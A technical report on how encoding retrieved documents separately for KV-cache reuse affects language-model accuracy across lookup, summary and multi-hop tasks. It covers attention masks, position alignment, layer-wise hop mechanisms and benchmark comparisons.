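# Which tasks survive when a language model encodes documents separately, and which break

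## What separate encoding leaves out

Large language models often answer questions from supplied documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks out passages that seem relevant, software puts them in the prompt ahead of the question, and the model generates an answer from the whole prompt. Most of the running time goes to processing the passages. In *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) timed 200 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several passages. The prompts averaged about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the answers fewer than five. Processing the prompts took 95.5% of the total time.

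Popular passages turn up for many different questions, so a system can process each passage once, on its own, store the result, and join the stored results when a question arrives. This avoids most of the computation, but the model processes each passage without using information from the others. Some tasks seem to tolerate this well and others badly, and researchers disagree about why. The tasks that do badly may need the passages combined early, or the joined results may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

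### Tokens, layers and the KV cache

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which updates a token's vector with information from other tokens. The layer's other operations process each token separately, so one token can affect another only through attention.

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the standard formulas. In each layer the model multiplies the vector of token i by three learned matrices, which yields a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then computes

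```
a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d)  /  Σ (t = 1 to i) exp(q_i · k_t / √d)

o_i  = Σ (j = 1 to i) a_ij v_j
```

where d is a scaling constant, the length of the vectors. The better the query of token i matches the key of token j, the larger the weight a_ij, and the output o_i is the weighted average of the values. Both sums stop at i. A token draws on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones, and this restriction goes by the name of causal attention.

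The model writes its answer one token at a time, and to generate each one it needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Serving software keeps these vectors in memory, for every token at every layer, so that the model does not have to compute them again. This stored data is called the KV cache, and it is large. For the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, Kwon and colleagues calculate 800 KB per token, since each of the 40 layers stores two vectors of 5,120 numbers at two bytes per number.

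A token's cache depends on the text before it, so the same sentence has a different cache after different text. Apart from position, a token's key and value at the first layer depend only on the token itself. Attention then mixes in the values of earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from that mixture. Each later layer does the same.

### One document, two caches

Take documents D_1 to D_n in the order in which they stand in the prompt, and write C_i for the cache of document i. Joint encoding processes all of them in one pass. Independent encoding processes each without the others and then lays the caches end to end. With F for the model's computation,

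```
joint encoding:         C_i = F(D_1, D_2, ..., D_i)
independent encoding:   C_i = F(D_i)
```

A block is a piece of text that the model encodes alone and the system stores as one cache. Joint and separate encoding produce the same cache for the first document but different caches from the second onward, because joint encoding processes each document with the earlier ones in view, but not the later ones. Many systems also put the same short instructions, the system prompt S, before every block, so the cache for document D_i is C_i = F(S, D_i), which still leaves out the other documents.

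An attention mask is a grid in which each row represents a token, and the marks in that row show which tokens it can get information from. Here is the mask for three documents, A, B and C, followed by a question, Q, each two tokens long.

```
        A1  A2  B1  B2  C1  C2  Q1  Q2
A1      o
A2      o   o
B1      x   x   o
B2      x   x   o   o
C1      x   x   x   x   o
C2      x   x   x   x   o   o
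Q1      o   o   o   o   o   o   o
Q2      o   o   o   o   o   o   o   o

o = link under both kinds of encoding
x = link under joint encoding only
```

Joint encoding has 36 links in every layer. Independent encoding loses 12 of them:

- from B to A (4 links)
- from C to A (4)
- from C to B (4)

It keeps 24:

- within each document (9 in all)
- from the question to all three documents (12)
- within the question (3)

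The loss grows with the number of documents. For n long documents of equal length, separate encoding removes roughly (n − 1)/n of the links among document tokens, or two thirds for three documents and nine tenths for ten. This fraction overstates the damage when attention puts most of its weight on a few tokens, as it commonly does.

Every question token, and every answer token after it, attends to every document at every layer, exactly as under joint encoding. Independent encoding therefore differs from schemes that process each passage separately and then combine or rank the results, which *CacheBlend* (2024) discusses under the names "MapReduce" and "Rerank". The model can still combine information from A and B, but only while it processes the question and writes the answer. Information from A can no longer reach the question indirectly, through the stored vectors of B.

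### Why an identical beginning is too much to ask

Prefix caching reuses a cache without changing the answer. When two requests begin with the same tokens, they share the cache for that beginning, and the model processes only the rest. The answer stays the same because later text cannot affect an earlier cache. According to *Mirage* (2026), a paper on the security of shared caches, open-source engines and commercial services have widely adopted prefix caching. It suits system prompts and long conversations, which keep growing from the same start.

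Prefix caching works poorly for retrieval. It can reuse only text that matches an earlier request continuously from the first token, but a retriever returns different documents in different orders depending on the question. Wang and colleagues point out that n documents can be ordered in n! ways, which is more than 3.6 million for ten documents. *CacheWeaver* (2026) illustrates the problem with two requests that share 80% of their documents but have no reusable prefix because the first document differs. *CacheBlend* observes that when the passages vary between requests, prefix caching saves little beyond the first passage.

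The potential for reuse is still large. *Cache-Craft* (2025) reports that 60% of requests in one retrieval system drew on the most popular 5% of text chunks. The figure was also 60% for the multi-passage benchmark MuSiQue, and 40% for another, 2WikiMQA. *ContextPilot* (2025) counts retrievals instead, and finds that the top 20% of documents account for 79.2% of them on MultihopRAG, 57.4% on NarrativeQA and 49.6% on QASPER. Benchmarks draw on limited collections and may exaggerate the overlap, but *RAGPulse* (2025), an open trace of a retrieval workload, shows the same skew towards a few documents. Text also repeats when software agents paste stored memories into their prompts. *Tessera* (2026) examined two such workloads and found that the repeated text often fell outside the matching prefix, where prefix caching cannot use it.

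One response is to rearrange the documents so that prompts share longer beginnings. This keeps reuse exact, and *ContextPilot* reports that it raised the cache hit ratio from 7% to about 34%. The other response is to reuse each document's cache wherever the document appears, even if the prompts begin differently. *DARIC* (2026) calls this position-independent reuse.

Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, built a testbed for this second approach and compared it with prefix caching on 2,500 simulated requests. With 30 GB of storage, 63.9% of tokens came from the cache, against 3.3% under prefix caching. Increasing storage to 1 TB raised the prefix caching figure only to 17.9%. The workload put prefix caching at a disadvantage by design, since four fifths of the requests placed their own timestamp before the document. Still, the gap shows that a small change at the start of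 a prompt can make an exact cache almost useless.

### Moving a cache to a new position

When a model encodes a block alone instead of jointly with the earlier documents, the block's tokens have the wrong positions and lack context from those documents. Only the positions can be corrected exactly with little compute.

Most current models represent word order with rotary position encoding. The model splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. It leaves the values alone. If R_n is the rotation for position n, the match between a query at position m and a key at position n is

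```
(R_m q) · (R_n k)  =  q · (R_(n−m) k)
```

so only the distance between the two tokens counts, as Xia, Pamnani and colleagues (2026), in *LazyAttention*, set out. The trouble is that ordinary caches hold keys with the rotation already applied; *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a survey, explains that this spares the model from rotating them again for each new token. A block encoded alone counts from its own beginning. Join three blocks of equal length without any correction and all three occupy the same positions, one on top of another, as far as attention can tell.

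The repair, called position alignment, is simple because turning a key by s_1 positions and then by s_2 more gives the same result as turning it once by s_1 + s_2. Wang and colleagues prove this from the addition formulas for sine and cosine. In their worked example, the system prompt occupies position 1 and the first document positions 2 to 4. The model encoded the second document directly behind the system prompt, at positions 2 to 5, but in the joined prompt it belongs at 5 to 8, so each of its keys must be rotated by three more positions. A system can also store the keys unrotated and rotate them when they are used, as KV-Repurpose does. *KVLINK* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with training. Whether the stored keys are rotated or unrotated, the model doesn't have to process the document tokens again.

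The correction is exact for a block that the model encoded alone. Shifting the block leaves all distances inside it unchanged, so attention within the block would give the same results at the new position, and only the rotation of the keys has to change. A shared system prompt complicates this slightly, because the model encoded the block close to the prompt. After the move, the block is further from the prompt, but its stored vectors still reflect the old distance.

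### The context that rotation cannot restore

There is no such shortcut for missing context. Under joint encoding, the first attention step mixes information from document A into document B's vectors, in proportions that depend on how B's queries match A's keys. Each later layer computes new queries, keys and values from the mixed vectors and mixes them again. Getting the exact vectors requires running B's tokens through the model with A in front of them, which is the computation the stored cache was meant to avoid.

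Wang and colleagues measured the resulting difference by summing the squared gaps between the joint and the independent vectors. The difference first appears at the second layer and grows from layer to layer, as one would expect if the first layer computes keys and values from each token alone. In one MuSiQue question they plotted, the second-layer gaps peaked mostly at the start of each document and were generally larger in documents further down the prompt. Both patterns fit the mask, because the opening tokens of a block have little text within the block to attend to, and later documents are cut off from more preceding documents.

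A large gap between vectors does not by itself mean that anything useful is lost. The missing part could be facts from the earlier documents, or only side effects of having other text in front. The trained methods, KVLink and Block-Attention (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024, *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*), are evidence of how far a model can adapt to separately encoded caches. An experiment in the appendix of *KV-Repurpose* directly tests the simpler question of whether a cache can carry recoverable content from earlier text at all.

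### A name that was not in the cached text

While developing their system, Ikeda and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes reproduced text that had preceded a cached passage, even though the new prompt did not contain that text. They tested this with 100 common surnames, 50 American and 50 Japanese. Each prompt began with "My name is" and a surname, followed by a delimiter that tells the software where the reusable segment starts. Next came a passage of context, the request "Here please remind my name", an instruction to state the name after an answer label, and a closing delimiter. The software stored the keys and values of the segment between the delimiters, and the surname was outside that segment.

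The second prompt contained no surname. It joined the stored cache to a question about the passage and again told the model to remember the name and state it. Ikeda and colleagues ran this three times for each of the 100 surnames and counted a leak if the correct name appeared at least once. They found leaks for 35 surnames. When they repeated the procedure with caches from a prompt that lacked the opening sentence with the name, no name leaked. This control matters because a model could guess a common surname.

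The model can only have recovered the surname from the stored vectors. When it built the cache, tokens after the first delimiter attended to the surname, and their keys and values kept enough information about it for the model to recover it when the surname itself was no longer present.

Because each name got three tries, the 35% rate could reflect leaks in as few as 35 of 300 runs, or about 12%. It is also unclear what the system stored. Ikeda and colleagues write that the cache came only from the context passage, but their printed template puts the request to recall the name before the closing delimiter, which would place it inside the stored segment. If the template is accurate, the cache included the tokens most likely to draw on the name. An ordinary passage, without an instruction to recall earlier text, might retain much less. The paper used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and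 presents the result as a brief observation. It shows that a cache can carry earlier text in recoverable form, but it doesn't measure how often one document picks up a fact from another that a later question will need.

Ikeda and colleagues treated the leak as a privacy risk, since a cache built during one user's request might reveal that user's text to someone else. KV-Repurpose therefore builds each document's cache in a separate request, after a system prompt that contains no user text. As a result, the cache also lacks information from the other documents, even when that information would have helped.

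## Combining documents before or after the question arrives

The two kinds of encoding give the model different material for its answer. Let q be the question, e(D_i) the cache of a document encoded alone, and g everything the model computes once the question arrives. Then

```
independent encoding:   answer = g(q, e(D_1), e(D_2), ..., e(D_n))

joint encoding:         answer = g(q, e(D_1), e(D_1, D_2), ..., e(D_1, ..., D_n))
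```

where e(D_1, D_2) is the cache of the second document, computed with the first in view.

Integration before the question means information from one document enters the stored vectors of another during encoding. Integration at question time is the combining that g does through the layers of the question tokens and the generated tokens. Joint encoding allows both, while independent encoding allows only the second. A task needs integration before the question if no g the model can carry out gives the right answer from separate caches.

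The condition "can carry out" matters because an unlimited g could reconstruct the documents from their separate caches and read them together. The keys and values at the first layer depend on the tokens alone, so the caches still determine the text of every document. Even a real model could copy all the documents into its output, where the copied tokens would attend to one another, although this would take more compute than the cache had saved. Independent encoding therefore preserves the text but omits computation that joint encoding would already have done. Whether a task needs that computation depends on how many layers the model has and how much it may write before it answers.

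### Documents, steps and encoding

It is easy to confuse this need with the number of documents a question draws on. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025), for instance, defines multi-hop question answering by document count: the answer requires information from m of the n supplied documents. The count leaves open whether the steps depend on one another, and whether any of them has to happen during encoding. Some invented examples:

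| Question | Where the evidence is | Steps | Link needed between blocks during encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is taller, the Orrin Tower or the Vale Tower? | Two documents, one per tower | Two lookups in any order, then a comparison | No |
| In which city does Mara's manager work? | One staff note: "Mara reports to Olu. Olu works in Leeds." | Two lookups, and the search for the city needs the manager's name | No |
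| How many jobs did Halden Marine cut? | One paragraph: "The company cut 400 jobs in March." | One lookup | Yes, from "the company" to Halden Marine |

The tower question uses two documents, but it names both towers, so the model can look up each height and compare them. The question about Mara requires two linked steps, but independent encoding doesn't disrupt them because both are within one block.

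The Halden Marine question looks easiest and is the most exposed. Suppose the system has cut a news article into paragraphs, and an earlier paragraph names the company. Under joint encoding, the vectors for "the company" can take in the name. If the model encodes the paragraph alone, they describe a company with no name. The model might still guess correctly at question time if the prompt mentions only one company. With five companies and five such paragraphs, it has little to go on except the order of the blocks. (If the retriever never fetched the earlier paragraph, joint encoding fails too.)

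### A bridge question, layer by layer

In a bridge question, the reader needs a fact from one document to know what to look for in another.

```
D_1:  The Salt Road is a 1987 film directed by Ana Ferreira.
D_2:  Ana Ferreira was born in Porto.
q:    Where was the director of The Salt Road born?
```

In the early layers, each document's tokens take in information from their neighbours. The tokens of the name combine, and in D_1 the name becomes linked to the film. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) finds that, in both models it examines, the representation of a multi-token word forms at the word's last token between layers 2 and 6. None of this requires a second document, so independent encoding preserves it.

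Under joint encoding, the mention of Ferreira in D_2 can attend to the mention in D_1 and incorporate the description "director of The Salt Road". A layer or so later, "Porto" can incorporate the same description by attending to the name beside it. When the question arrives, its phrase "the director of The Salt Road" matches "Porto" directly, so one lookup is enough.

When the documents are encoded independently, the cache of D_2 contains nothing that connects Ferreira with a film. The question tokens have to retrieve her name from D_1 at one layer and use it to search D_2 at a later layer, because a query can contain only information from earlier layers.

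```
                          via the documents           via the question
                          (joint encoding only)       (both kinds of encoding)

while encoding D_2        "Ana Ferreira" in D_2       no link to D_1
                          takes in the film
                          from D_1

question, some layer      finds "Porto" in D_2        finds "Ana Ferreira" in D_1

question, later layer     (not needed)                finds "Porto" in D_2
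```

The route via the documents depends on their order, because only the later document's vectors can include information from the earlier one. If D_2 comes first, its vectors cannot contain anything about the film. The film document's vectors could then include Ferreira's birthplace, but the model would have to store the birthplace with a film credit before anyone had asked for it. *Cache-Craft* points out that even reordering the preceding chunks changes a chunk's stored vectors.

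### How many hops fit into the layers

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on a simplified version of the bridge problem. Each prompt contained five chains of the form A→B, B→C, shuffled together, and ended with one of the A's. The model had to give the matching C. It first learned to guess among the five possible endings, and after about 800 training steps its accuracy rose abruptly towards 100%.

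Guo and colleagues then worked out how the trained network solved the task. In the first layer, the second item of each pair copies the item before it. In the next layer, the query token finds the B next to its A, and in the last layer it uses this B to find C. The researchers contrast this with a mechanism from earlier theoretical work that combines the pairs before the question, in which C finds the earlier mention of B and takes in A before the query plays any part. The network did not learn this mechanism, although the attention mask allowed it. The learned solution doesn't link pairs until the query arrives, so in principle it would also work if the model had encoded every pair separately.

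Answering a k-hop question through the query takes k + 1 layers, one for the initial copying and one for each hop. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough if earlier tokens combine links among themselves.

| Hops | One hop per layer | Links combined in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 layers | 3 layers |
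| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

Early integration saves no layers for two hops. Its advantage becomes large only for chains much longer than those in the usual benchmarks, such as MuSiQue, whose questions have two to four hops.

Large models take more than one layer to complete a hop. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Hopping Too Late* with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They took the model's internal vector at a given token and layer, inserted it into another prompt that asks for a description, and checked whether the model then named John Lennon (the bridge) or Yoko Ono (the answer). The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable, counting only the cases where it did.

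| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge, when the model answered correctly | Bridge, when it answered wrongly | Answer, when it answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

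In every model, the bridge appears several layers before the answer. Biran and colleagues suspect that models often fail because the bridge appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the answer. The averages support this only partly. In failed cases, the bridge came clearly later for both LLaMA 3 models and Pythia 12B, but slightly earlier for two other models. Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between process it again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, which is an upper limit because a question counted as corrected if any choice of layers produced the right answer.

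Other studies find the same sequence. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studies up to four hops and finds that shallower layers handle the earlier hops and deeper layers handle the later ones. It also finds that only the last token of the prompt consistently holds all the intermediate names. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places the transition between two hops at layer 5 of the model it studies.

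All of these models except Guo and colleagues' had to recall facts from their weights, where a fact may be available at some layers but not others. A document in the prompt is less restrictive because its cache has keys and values at every layer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) compared the two situations using invented facts about who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. Models that had learned the two facts in separate training examples could not combine them in an immediate answer and scored at chance. When the facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten unrelated sets, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some questions without further training. But the prompt was jointly encoded, so this result alone doesn't show which route the model took.

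The separately trained models did well once they could reason in writing, and the same explanation applies to cached documents. Once a model has written "Ana Ferreira", the name is processed from the first layer like any other text, so the model can use all its layers for the next search. The number of hops then depends on how much the model writes rather than on its depth. A question may therefore require documents to be combined before it arrives if the model has to answer at once, but not if the model can write out the intermediate name.

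### Which route do models take?

An attention layer consists of several heads, which compute attention in parallel. In *Read the Route*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that resolve a bridge when Qwen3-4B reads retrieved passages followed by a question. In one example, the question is where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died, and it does not name the author, Pope John XXIII. Eight of the model's 1,152 heads, all in layers 18 to 22 of 36, carry information from the passage's mention of the pope to the words "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*" in the question.

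Liu and colleagues then replaced the output of these eight heads with its average. Accuracy on two-hop MuSiQue questions fell from 40.1% to 19.7% when the question only described the bridge, but from 62.5% to 53.6% when it named the bridge. Disabling eight random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by at most four points. Most of the drop remained when they disabled the heads only at the words of the description. This is good evidence that the model finds the bridge largely at question time, even under joint encoding, when it could have done part of the work earlier. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for the heads that perform the next step, carrying the bridge into the final answer, and that contribute when the model has to infer the bridge's name but not when the prompt supplies it.

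Liu and colleagues also encoded each passage separately and kept the token positions of the joint prompt. They scored the heads by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right entity ranks first among the candidates, 1/2 when second, and so on. Separate encoding lowered the score from 0.734 to 0.512 on 400 generated test questions. Chance is 0.169, so the heads kept about 60% of their advantage over chance.

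Missing integration does not easily explain this drop, because each of those test questions describes an entity through a fact from a single passage, so the cache of that passage should contain the link. The heads may work less well on vectors that differ from those they were trained on. The surrounding passages might also help the model tell similar entities apart, or different heads might take over when the caches are separate, since Liu and colleagues selected these eight under joint encoding.

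Models may also do little to prepare documents for questions they haven't seen. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two explanations for why stored vectors are useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes features for future use even if they don't help with the present token. In "breadcrumbs", features that help with the present token also happen to help later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested these explanations on the language model Gemma 2, using simple linear predictors of tokens a few places ahead. The predictors relied less on pre-cached features than on features that serve the immediate prediction, which favours breadcrumbs.

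That experiment tested only up to five tokens ahead, and documents are much further apart. But if the breadcrumbs explanation also holds over long distances, D_2 will mostly contain whatever helped the model predict the text of D_2. "Director of The Salt Road" could well be there, because it helps with the rest of an article about Ferreira. The result of comparing two towers' heights probably won't be, unless the comparison comes up later in the text.

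### The explanation and how it could fail

The explanation that this report tests has four premises:

1. Joint encoding writes information from earlier documents into the stored vectors of later ones, and independent encoding prevents this.
2. Models use that information for some of their answers.
3. The question tokens and generated tokens can make up for only part of it, because the number of layers and the length of the output are limited.
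4. Tasks differ in how much of it they use, and the loss from independent encoding grows with that amount.

The attention mask and the surname experiment support premise 1. Premise 2 is much less secure, since both the small transformer and Qwen3-4B did much of their linking at question time. In *Graph-KV*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless start from a similar premise, arguing that independent encoding discards relations between documents that multi-hop reasoning needs. Their method restores some of these relations by encoding selected documents again with access to the caches of related documents. Repeating this step after the first round brought no significant gains on their tasks, so if those tasks benefit from early integration, they don't seem to need much of it.

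The predictions have to come from the structure of each task. Labelling tasks as needing integration because they show large losses would make the explanation impossible to disprove.

| Task | Prediction | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact stated in full in one block | Almost no loss | A large loss |
| Summarizing several documents | Small loss, since the model can combine them as it writes | As much loss as on bridge questions |
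| Answering a bridge question | Clear loss for immediate answers, growing with the number of hops; less with written reasoning | No more loss than on lookups in prompts of the same length |
| Comparing named items on a stated property | Small loss | A large loss even though the model finds both values |
| Choosing the best of several candidates | Larger loss, if the model judges later candidates against earlier ones while encoding them | The same choices as under joint encoding |
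| Counting across documents | Small loss if the documents' counts simply add up, larger if the same item recurs | The same loss for both kinds of count |
| Resolving a reference to text in another block | Large loss | Little loss even when several referents are possible |

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* provides some early support for the lookup prediction. In its tests, a model found every planted fact in contexts of 32,000 to a million tokens, even though it had encoded each piece of text with no preceding context.

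Measuring the need for integration prompt by prompt would be better still. *Cache-Craft* compares how strongly a chunk attends to the chunk before it with how strongly it attends to itself. In one example, the two ranges of attention weights overlapped heavily, and reusing the cache gave a wrong answer. In another, they overlapped less, and the answer was right. Two examples can't establish a rule, but the measure doesn't depend on task labels.

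The rival explanation is that joined caches are unlike anything the model was trained on. If so, accuracy should fall even on simple lookups, and a repair could restore accuracy on bridge questions without passing information between documents. A repair that only rescales attention would be the clearest test, because it leaves the stored documents as separate as before. Results from further training are harder to interpret, because training may adapt the model to the unfamiliar caches, but it may also teach the model to do at question time what it used to do during encoding. If training restored all the lost accuracy, bridge questions would not require combining documents during encoding, though the original model might still have relied on it.

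## Measured losses across task types

How badly a task suffers under separate encoding depends partly on how one measures the loss. Let J be the score under joint encoding, I the score under independent encoding, and N the score when the model gets the question without any documents. Three measures are common:

```
absolute loss  =  J − I

relative loss  =  (J − I) / J

gap recovered  =  (I − N) / (J − N)
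```

Absolute loss is the number of points lost on the benchmark's own scale. Relative loss is the share of the joint score that is lost. Gap recovered is the share of the documents' contribution to the joint score, J − N, that remains after separate encoding. It is 1 when separate encoding matches the joint score, 0 when the cached documents help no more than having none, and negative when they make the answers worse than having none.

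The measures can rank tasks differently, as two invented examples show.

| Task | N | J | I | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions about famous people | .60 | .80 | .70 | .10 | 12.5% | .50 |
| Questions about an unpublished audit | .05 | .30 | .24 | .06 | 20% | .76 |

Separate encoding takes more points from the quiz, but the audit loses a larger share of its score. The quiz also does worse on gap recovered, the share of the documents' benefit that remains under separate encoding. The model can answer most of the quiz questions without the documents, and separate encoding loses half of the points the documents added.

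Gap recovered is usually the most useful of the three for comparing tasks, because it excludes what the model could have answered from memory. But when documents add little, J − N is small, and a point or two of noise can change the ratio a lot. The ratio also depends on whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it has no documents, because that affects N.

The underlying scores also take some care to read. Most question-answering benchmarks use token-level F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Porto", the answer "Porto, Portugal" scores two thirds. Summaries are usually scored with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and a reference, even if other words come between them. A good summary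 can use quite different words from the reference, so even strong models score only 0.2 to 0.3, and small differences are hard to interpret.

### GPT-OSS-120B on seven datasets

Ikeda and colleagues, whose testbed produced the surname leak, also measured answer quality on seven datasets from LongBench, a benchmark of long-document tasks. They used GPT-OSS-120B and averaged three runs. Their software stored each document as one block and reused it after a different system prompt from the one used during encoding. Position alignment was the only repair. They published the N, J and I scores. The other columns are calculated from those scores, which have only two decimals.

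| Dataset | Task | N | J | I | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | Questions on one scientific paper | .04 | .42 | .42 | .00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop questions | .11 | .71 | .60 | .11 | 15% | .82 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi-hop questions | .12 | .80 | .50 | .30 | 38% | .56 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop questions | .11 | .61 | .40 | .21 | 34% | .58 |
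| QMSum | Summary of one meeting transcript | .07 | .20 | .19 | .01 | 5% | .92 |
| GovReport | Summary of one government report | .03 | .26 | .26 | .00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Multi-News | Summary of several news articles | .04 | .22 | .17 | .05 | 23% | .72 |

On HotpotQA, providing the documents raises the score from .11 to .71 when they are encoded jointly, a gain of .60. With separate caches, the gain is .49, about 82% of the gain from joint encoding.

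Because the scores are rounded, some of the order is uncertain. 2WikiMultihopQA could be anywhere from .54 to .57 and MuSiQue from .56 to .60, so either might be the worse of the two. QMSum could be anywhere from .85 to 1.

Whether Multi-News or HotpotQA loses more depends on the measure. Multi-News loses fewer than half as many points as HotpotQA, but a larger share of its score and of its gap, and rounding can't account for the larger shares. They are somewhat at odds with the explanation, which predicts that summaries lose less than bridge questions. But Multi-News is scored with ROUGE-L and HotpotQA with F1, and a loss of a twentieth of a point of ROUGE-L could reflect shorter or differently worded summaries as easily as missing facts.

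Ikeda and colleagues also replaced the default 80-token system prompt in front of the cached documents with two longer ones, of 496 and 2,016 tokens, that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Most scores barely changed, though HotpotQA fell from .60 to .56 with the longest prompt. GovReport fell from .26 to .21 and then to .19, or about .70 of the gap. Each GovReport prompt contains one document, so missing information from other documents can't be the cause. But the study has no joint-encoding scores with these longer prompts, and instructions written for a different chatbot may change how GPT-OSS-120B writes summaries.

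### Large differences between models

Results from one model don't show how much of this is peculiar to GPT-OSS-120B. In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters to compare repairs under the same conditions, since each repair's own paper uses different tasks and models. Cestola, Xia and colleagues (2026) had earlier compared several such methods in *An experimental study of KV cache reuse strategies in chunk-level caching systems*. They concluded that all the methods had basic limitations, either in accuracy or in where they can be used, and that a combination was more accurate.

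*KVShareArena* has 2,150 questions: 1,000 from Qasper, 150 from MultiFieldQA, whose questions each concern a single document, and 1,000 from HotpotQA. The prompts are up to 29,000 tokens long and contain 2 to 43 blocks. The models encode each block without a system prompt before it. Shi and colleagues measured the no-document and joint scores on the same questions for every model and dataset, so the values of gap recovered in the table are their own. These values are for position alignment alone; several repairs raise the multi-hop average to between .44 and .52.

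| Model | Layers | Scientific-paper questions (Qasper) | Single-document questions (MultiFieldQA) | Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | .50 | .41 | .32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | .57 | .40 | .03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | .65 | .58 | .19 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | .68 | .71 | .10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | .75 | .65 | .41 |
| Average | | .63 | .55 | .21 |

Multi-hop questions do worst in all five models, as expected if answering them requires the model to combine information from the documents before it reads the question. But the models differ almost as much as the tasks do. On multi-hop questions, Llama-3.1-8B recovers .38 more of the gap than Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, while the averages for scientific-paper and multi-hop questions differ by .42.

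Neither size nor depth explains the differences between models. Qwen3-4B does better on multi-hop questions than the three larger Qwen models. If models lost accuracy because they had too few layers to combine documents at question time, deeper models should recover more. But Llama-3.1-8B has the fewest layers and recovers the most, while the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B recovers only .10. Five models are too few to rule out an effect of depth, but these results don't suggest that depth is the main limit.

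Qwen3-8B may have used the cached documents even though its recovery was only .03. HotpotQA's questions are about facts from Wikipedia, and the model can answer some of them from memory. The joined caches could help it with some questions but make it miss others that it would otherwise have got right, and the two effects would nearly cancel in the average.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the documents add .474 F1 on single-document questions and .289 on multi-hop questions. Multiplying each gain by the share lost under separate encoding gives an absolute loss of about .17 F1 in both cases. Separate encoding therefore appears to hurt this model equally on the two tasks if only F1 points are reported, even though it removes a larger share of the gain on multi-hop questions.

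The figures for Qwen3-8B are also inconsistent. By the same calculation, its absolute loss on HotpotQA is about .33. An appendix on caches written by other models gives Qwen3-8B a joint score of .559 and an independent score of .394, a loss of .165, even though those runs used no repair. The appendix may cover a different selection of questions, but Shi and colleagues don't say so. I would therefore treat the .03 as less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

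GPT-OSS-120B recovered .82 of the gap on HotpotQA, far more than any of these models. It is at least four times as large, its caches came from documents encoded behind a system prompt, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *CacheRepair*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) told the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B to return only a minimal answer phrase and stopped it after 32 tokens. On MuSiQue, its F1 fell from .316 under joint encoding to .146 with position-aligned caches, a relative loss of 54%, compared with 34% for GPT-OSS-120B. This fits the prediction that written reasoning reduces the loss, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

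### Where the text is cut

Both broad studies find the largest losses on multi-hop questions. They cut the text differently, however, and this changes what their single-document scores measure.

Ikeda and colleagues store each document whole, so a Qasper, QMSum or GovReport prompt contains one block, and its cache lacks only the new system prompt. The perfect recovery on Qasper shows that the model can read a cache at a new position. It hardly tests missing context, because the model encoded the whole paper in one pass.

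The same applies to their results on LongBench Pro, a newer benchmark with 25 tasks. The average score was .43 with reused caches, .45 with joint encoding and .11 without documents, so reused caches kept about .94 of the gain from having the documents. With the two longer system prompts, reused caches scored .45 and .44. However, the software stored each question's entire context as a single block, so the model read the documents together even when there were several. These figures are therefore not broad evidence that separate encoding is safe.

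Shi and colleagues cut the single documents into windows of 512 tokens, so a paper of 5,120 tokens becomes ten blocks. The claim that "our method" improved a score may be in one window and the description of the method in another, which is the same difficulty as with Halden Marine. With this splitting, all five models lose between a quarter and a half of the gap on Qasper. HotpotQA keeps its natural boundaries, with one block for each Wikipedia article.

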